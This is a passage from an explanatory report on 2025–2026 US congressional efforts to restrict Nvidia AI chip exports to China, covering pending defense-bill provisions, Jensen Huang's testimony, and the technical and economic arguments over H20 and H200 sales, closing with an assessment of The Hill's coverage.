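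The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the advanced machines China needs to make its own chips. It covers companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and would give their home governments 150 days to align their own controls. Servicing matters because these machines need regular maintenance. Faisal reports that negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted tools with a requirement for US permission. The change is financially important to ASML, which expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year.

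Lawmakers were also pushing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's chips in foreign data centers. BIS's November rule addressed the same problem by regulating the sale of the chips. The latest AI Overwatch text also covers remote access, and Republican Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania backed that language.

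### The Republican split

Moolenaar, Mast, Banks and Ricketts all backed objections or bills, but they did not necessarily blame the president. When Moolenaar asked for a briefing on the H200 decision, he praised the strategic advantage Trump had won in his first term and warned that the sales risked undercutting it. *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry* (Roy, 2025) quotes this wording, which let Moolenaar oppose the policy while presenting himself as a defender of Trump's record.

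Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) quoted one person who had heard no support in the House for the administration's policy on chip exports, but some members were quieter about it. Representative Jefferson Shreve of Indiana had not spoken out against Trump's H200 decision, but in January he and California Democrat Sydney Kamlager-Dove proposed letting BIS hire 25 technical experts. Members could support that bill without taking a position on the decision, and BIS needed the staff to process the new licenses.

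Some Republicans defended the sales. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that they shared the administration's view that the H200 would keep China dependent on American technology. Democrats accused Trump of using the chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks.

In November 2026, on the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a "developing consensus" in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Lawmakers were also criticizing Lutnick because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

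The scandal was only part of the explanation. Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska, appearing on CBS's *Face the Nation* with Mike Turner of Ohio, Michael McCaul of Texas and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, said that Republicans had acted as a "rubber stamp" for two years and had suffered for it in the midterm elections. *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026), an account of the interview, says Bacon wanted to know what had gone to China and whether Lutnick had approved it. Turner complained that the administration was withholding information and that the House inquiry had excluded the Intelligence Committee. Bacon and McCaul had chosen not to seek reelection, so criticism was less risky for them than for colleagues who will face Republican primary voters again.

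### Huang before Congress

On December 1 the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China interviewed Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Huang told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged it. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls. It could have done so even if chips were smuggled, since a company may sell lawfully to a buyer who then smuggles the goods, but his admission makes it harder to argue against Congress requiring tracking.

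In his opening remarks, Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act and was now claiming to support it.

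Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, connected the scandal to export policy. Jensen Huang had testified that he never gave sensitive information to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Gallego replied that spies also influence their targets, and that Jensen Huang had been seeing her while he lobbied Congress, according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*. This is a reason to examine Nvidia's lobbying, but not evidence that she shaped it.

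Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Unlike Huang, Lutnick can explain why the department approved particular licenses.

### The defense bill in December 2026

Lawmakers are trying to pass the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act as part of the defense bill. The same approach failed for the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but the new bills have more support in the House. By mid-July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three, and senators were preparing to add them to their defense bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In August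 the conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action urged House leaders to keep the bills in the final text (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions. After Huang's resignation, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, still argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that a defense bill without the provisions would protect American technology and spare the chip industry.

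Scott gave his approval on December 3, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called this the first sign that he supported the measures. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed, and that they expected to release the package within days.

The Blackwell ban in the package lasts at least 18 months, down from two years in the House committee's version. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the ban could end as early as June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. A two-year ban would have left him about a month. He could not offer Blackwell chips to Xi in trade talks while the ban is in force. The immediate cost to Nvidia looks small, because the administration already keeps Blackwells out of China and the company has told investors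 to expect no revenue there. Nvidia has also stopped selling H200s under license, although it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

Trump could veto the defense bill, but he wants its military spending. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass at up to 65 percent. Any that do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

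## What are the national-security arguments, and how does Shapero's reporting set them out?

Both sides in the fight over the defense bill say they want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Opponents of selling American chips to China fear the chips will strengthen its military and AI companies. Supporters of the sales think a ban would mostly help Huawei. Much of the disagreement is about what each chip does well and how many chips China can make for itself.

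### Why a slow chip can be good at inference

Chinese AI companies wanted the H20 in early 2025 because it suited inference, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025). The chip has only about a seventh of the H100's computing score, but inference often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

A language model generates text in fragments, each about as long as a short word. For every fragment, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does a little arithmetic with each one. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and each takes up one byte. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read them all. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond. An H200 calculates almost seven times as fast but reads memory only 20 percent faster, so for a single user it would generate about 69 fragments per second, compared with 57 on the H20.

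In training, the chip reads each weight once and applies it to thousands of fragments together. Arithmetic then takes most of the time, so a company needs nearly seven H20s to do the work of one H200. Serving many users at once has a similar effect. In this simplified example, arithmetic starts to limit the H20 at about 37 simultaneous users and the H200 at about 200.

The following figures come from the manufacturers' specifications. The computing score is the one BIS uses in its rules, and memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads its memory.

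| Chip | Computing score | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,800 | 3.2 |

The 910C was Huawei's leading chip in 2025. NBC Palm Springs (2025) described Huawei's chips as comparable to the H20 in performance but behind in memory bandwidth. By its specifications, the 910C has more than five times the H20's computing speed, but its memory is 20 percent slower. These figures don't account for software or reliability, which also affect how much work a chip gets done.

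A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China. That ratio fits a comparison with the H20, which China could buy under license. The H200 has a much smaller advantage over the 910C, with about 25% more computing speed and 50% more memory bandwidth. The speaker also said China did not plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for two years.

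### The supercomputer in Moolenaar's letter

Representative John Moolenaar argued against selling the H20 because of its technical strengths. He wrote in a July 18, 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could produce, particularly in memory. The chip's specifications support this claim for memory but not for computing speed.

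Moolenaar also argued that Chinese companies were combining H20s into supercomputers in violation of US rules. BIS restricts the supply of chips for supercomputers in China, even if each chip is weak enough to avoid the ordinary license requirement. One way to meet its definition is to perform 200 petaflops, or 200,000 trillion operations per second, on 32-bit numbers within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. Moolenaar put this at roughly 4,550 H20s. He did not give a speed for each chip, but the division is simple:

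200,000 trillion ÷ 4,550 ≈ 44 trillion operations per second

This matches the H20's speed on 32-bit numbers. The chip is much faster on the 8-bit numbers common in AI, at 296 trillion operations per second, and multiplying that by 8 gives its export score of 2,368. Nvidia had cut the H20's 8-bit speed heavily to get under the export threshold but kept more of its 32-bit speed. An H200 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 3,000 of them would reach the supercomputer line. A buyer would need only about 50% more H20s than H200s to reach it, even though the H20's export score is less than a sixth of the H200's.

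Moolenaar's example was Tencent, the Chinese internet company, which had reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. He wrote that the project "almost certainly" used a cluster above the threshold. He inferred this from the size of the project, but Tencent could have used a smaller cluster for longer. His broader point, which doesn't depend on Tencent, was that a limit on each chip does not limit how much computing power a buyer can assemble from many of them.

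### Military use

On December 8, 2025, hours before Trump approved H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network smuggling the same chips into China. The department called the chips "integral to modern military applications". Seven Democratic senators quoted those words to Lutnick four days later, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). An earlier letter from Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey, also published by the committee (2025), cited a November smuggling case in which the department had said China wanted such chips for military modernization, weapons design and surveillance.

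Prosecutors have a reason to stress the danger of smuggled goods, so their statements are weaker evidence than documented military use. But those statements make it harder for the same administration to present the sales as harmless.

The House Select Committee on China gave a more specific example in January 2026, saying that Nvidia products used by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, "ended up supporting an AI model used by the PLA", China's military, according to SpaceDaily's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'* (2026). DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the military could use one without owning an American chip. The example supports the claim that commercial sales can help the military indirectly, but it does not show that there are Nvidia chips in a military data center.

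Nvidia's main reply, in a statement quoted in NewsNation's *Trump’s China deal on Nvidia, AMD AI chips prompts security concerns*, was that the H20 was not meant for armed forces or government systems. It added that China's government had never relied on American chips for its operations. Even if that is right, the reply addresses only direct purchases, not what the military can do with models that private companies build. Liza Tobin, who was China director at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told NewsNation that the chips are "inherently dual use".

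License conditions can forbid military use, but enforcing them requires knowing who has the chips. In 2025 Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia's customers "monitor themselves very carefully", according to Tom's Hardware. Senators Banks and Warren later called this and other statements by Nvidia executives "materially false or misleading". In December 2026 Huang testified that he now believed smuggling was happening, which makes self-monitoring a weak safeguard.

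### China's shortage and the American lead

Opponents have better numbers for the claim that American chips would relieve a Chinese shortage. In his July letter, Moolenaar cited Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. American companies were expected to deploy more than 14 million. The historian Chris Miller told PBS News in December 2025 that the United States and its partners would make over 95 percent of the world's AI chips in 2026, and China less than 5 percent.

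One million H200s, roughly what the January 2026 rule could allow, would have about six times the computing power of 200,000 Huawei 910Cs. The gap could be larger. Tom's Hardware thinks Kessler's figure assumes 200,000 pieces of silicon for the older Ascend 910B. Each 910C uses two, so that would be enough for only 100,000 910Cs.

Chinese buyers have behaved as if they can't get enough good chips at home, although Nvidia said in its August 2025 statement that China had an "ample supply of domestic chips to meet its needs". Warren and Kim noted that DeepSeek's chief executive called the ban on chip shipments his biggest problem. Smugglers would also have few customers if local chips were good enough and plentiful.

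Supporters of the sales can also point to smuggling, since China may already have many of the chips that the controls are meant to keep out. Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025) made this point, citing a Financial Times report that over $1 billion worth of banned chips had entered China through the black market. At roughly $23,500 each, $1 billion would buy about 42,000 H100s, and fewer at a smuggler's price. That is only about 4 percent of the million H200s that the January rule could allow. Unless smuggling is far larger than reported, licensed sales could add many more chips than smuggling has.

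Whether this would narrow the American lead depends partly on what the chips are compared with. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", and Lutnick said China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. Moolenaar replied that the chips should be compared with those China could make in large numbers. He proposed a limit that would rise with Chinese technology and stay slightly above it.

Whether the H20 met such a limit would depend on how BIS measured performance. It would pass easily on computing speed, since the 910C is faster. The H20 has 25 percent more memory bandwidth, which BIS might or might not consider a slight lead. Moolenaar also wanted to count only Chinese chips "available at a relevant scale", so Huawei's low output would count against the sale even if one of its chips matched the H20.

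The H20's strength at inference matters for the lead because AI companies use inference to improve models as well as to serve customers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 generate long chains of working before they answer. During part of their training, they use inference to generate many attempts at a problem, and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Axios (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation was circulating a paper in Congress that called the H20 ideal for improving models like DeepSeek's.

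The lead also has a commercial side. Hausenloy (2025) argued in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* that continued sales would let China deploy AI on a massive scale. Moolenaar worried that Chinese companies would use American chips to build free models and make them the world standard. An American company can sell the most capable model and still lose customers to one that is nearly as good and much cheaper. In May 2026, Semafor quoted an expert's rough guess that a Chinese model might be 90 percent as good at 10 percent of the cost.

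### Supply for American buyers

Tobin and the Democratic senators, like supporters of the GAIN AI Act, also argued that selling chips to China would leave fewer for other customers. Gregory Allen of CSIS explained in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, cannot produce enough to meet demand.

Nvidia said there was no evidence that American buyers could not get advanced chips on time. Tom's Hardware considered this technically true because Chinese customers could buy only the H20, while Americans could buy better chips. But the H20 and H200 belong to the same Hopper generation, and TSMC makes both with the same process, so a production slot used for the H20 is unavailable for the H200, even if no American wants an H20.

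Allen's argument is weaker for chips that already exist, such as the H20s left in Nvidia's inventory in April 2025, because selling those took nothing from American buyers. It is stronger for the H200, which has customers everywhere. Nvidia could settle much of this dispute by publishing its delivery times, but it also has the most to gain from selling to both American and Chinese buyers.

### Dependence on American technology

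Fortune (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. To move to Huawei's chips, a company must adapt and retest its code, which is expensive after years of work in CUDA. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to improve the software for Huawei's.

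Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* concluded that the plan to keep China dependent on American AI technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military whose work helped persuade the first Trump administration to sanction a Chinese chipmaker, told Taiwan News that Beijing did not intend to depend on Nvidia long term. In May 2026 China banned imports of some Nvidia chips, which makes it harder to keep the country dependent on those chips.

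Chinese companies' use of smuggled chips and foreign data centers suggests that many still prefer Nvidia. This shows that their dependence on CUDA is real but can survive without licensed sales. That dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington is willing to cut off supplies, and each interruption, such as the one in April 2025, gives Beijing another reason to invest in Huawei.

Tobin thought China could have leverage too. In August 2025 the Chinese government questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips and discouraged people from buying them. Tobin said China had some rational concerns but was also using them as a pretext to get more from Nvidia, perhaps including information that would help it copy the chips. Nvidia replied that its products take tens of thousands of engineering years to create and that by the time one reaches the market, the company is far along with the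 next design.

### Huawei's home market

Supporters also argue that a ban leads customers to buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia. The White House said that withholding the H20 could help China leapfrog the United States, according to Semafor's *Debatable* (2025). Mark Dalton, a former Navy strategic planner, similarly argued in R Street Institute's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits* that the controls gave Chinese companies "an imperative" to make their own advanced chips, which they would then build into AI systems in China and in the countries that buy Chinese technology.

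Some evidence supports the argument that export controls push China to develop its own chips. Ruwitch (2025), in *In the shadow of U.S. export controls, China rallies its own chip industry*, reported for NPR that Chinese chipmakers were working hard to overcome the Western restrictions. Rhodium also thinks the Biden-era controls greatly accelerated China's push for self-reliance. But lifting the controls would not necessarily reverse that push, because Chinese leaders now know that Washington can cut off their supply.

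In the short term, manufacturing limits Huawei's sales more than demand does. If Huawei can make only 200,000 chips and Chinese companies want many more, it can sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Moolenaar therefore doubted that a ban on the H20 would simply move sales to Chinese suppliers. American sales would hurt Huawei only once it could make more chips than it could sell. By then Beijing could protect Huawei with import restrictions, which it has already begun to use.

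An Nvidia spokesperson told Axios in January 2026 that critics of the H200 decision were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors" on US trade blacklists. This argument assumes that Huawei could supply the customers Nvidia loses. If it can't, a ban leaves some Chinese companies without chips, which is what the critics want.

### Revenue for research

Nvidia designs a new generation of chips every year or two, and sales in China help pay for that work. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the company earned about $17 billion there, or 13 percent of its revenue, and spent about $13 billion on research worldwide. The Chinese market was valuable, but Nvidia could have paid for all of its research without it.

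Supporters also have to answer Allen's point about supply. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to someone else, leaving China costs it little revenue. If it cannot, sales to China bring in extra money without taking chips from American buyers. So the revenue argument is strongest when the supply argument is weakest. Whether Nvidia can sell all its chips elsewhere may change within a few years, since TSMC can add capacity and demand for AI chips can fall.

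### How The Hill covered the August 2025 deal

The Hill set out many of these arguments in August 2025, after Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their China revenue. NewsNation, which belongs to the same media group, carried the story without a byline, so it is evidence of The Hill's coverage but none of it can be credited to Shapero.

Shapero's story gives the critics' case first and at greater length. She opens with "cries" that the White House is selling out American security, and she quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, before anyone else. He, Moolenaar and two other members of Congress criticize the deal, as do Tobin and Peter Harrell of the Carnegie Endowment. Shapero does not mention that Harrell worked in the Biden White House, which wrote the original controls.

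On the other side, Nvidia, Lutnick and the White House press secretary defend the deal, and all three had a direct interest in doing so. The story summarizes the argument about dependence fairly but quotes no independent expert who believes it, although several were making it that summer. It includes a full reply from Nvidia on military use but no response from anyone to Tobin's claim about scarce supply.

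The story gives no figures for the chips' performance, Huawei's output or the number of H20s China might buy, so readers cannot judge Nvidia's claim that China already has enough chips. That claim is also hard to reconcile with the administration's argument, reported earlier in the story, that sales would keep China dependent. The story first describes the payment as a share of profits, which would be much less than a share of revenue.

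The Hill presents one exchange more directly in another unbylined report, a short one on Moolenaar's July letter. It gives Lutnick's "fourth best" remark, then Moolenaar's reply that the H20 should be compared with Chinese chips. It leaves out Moolenaar's main evidence that the H20 would make a difference, the estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips.
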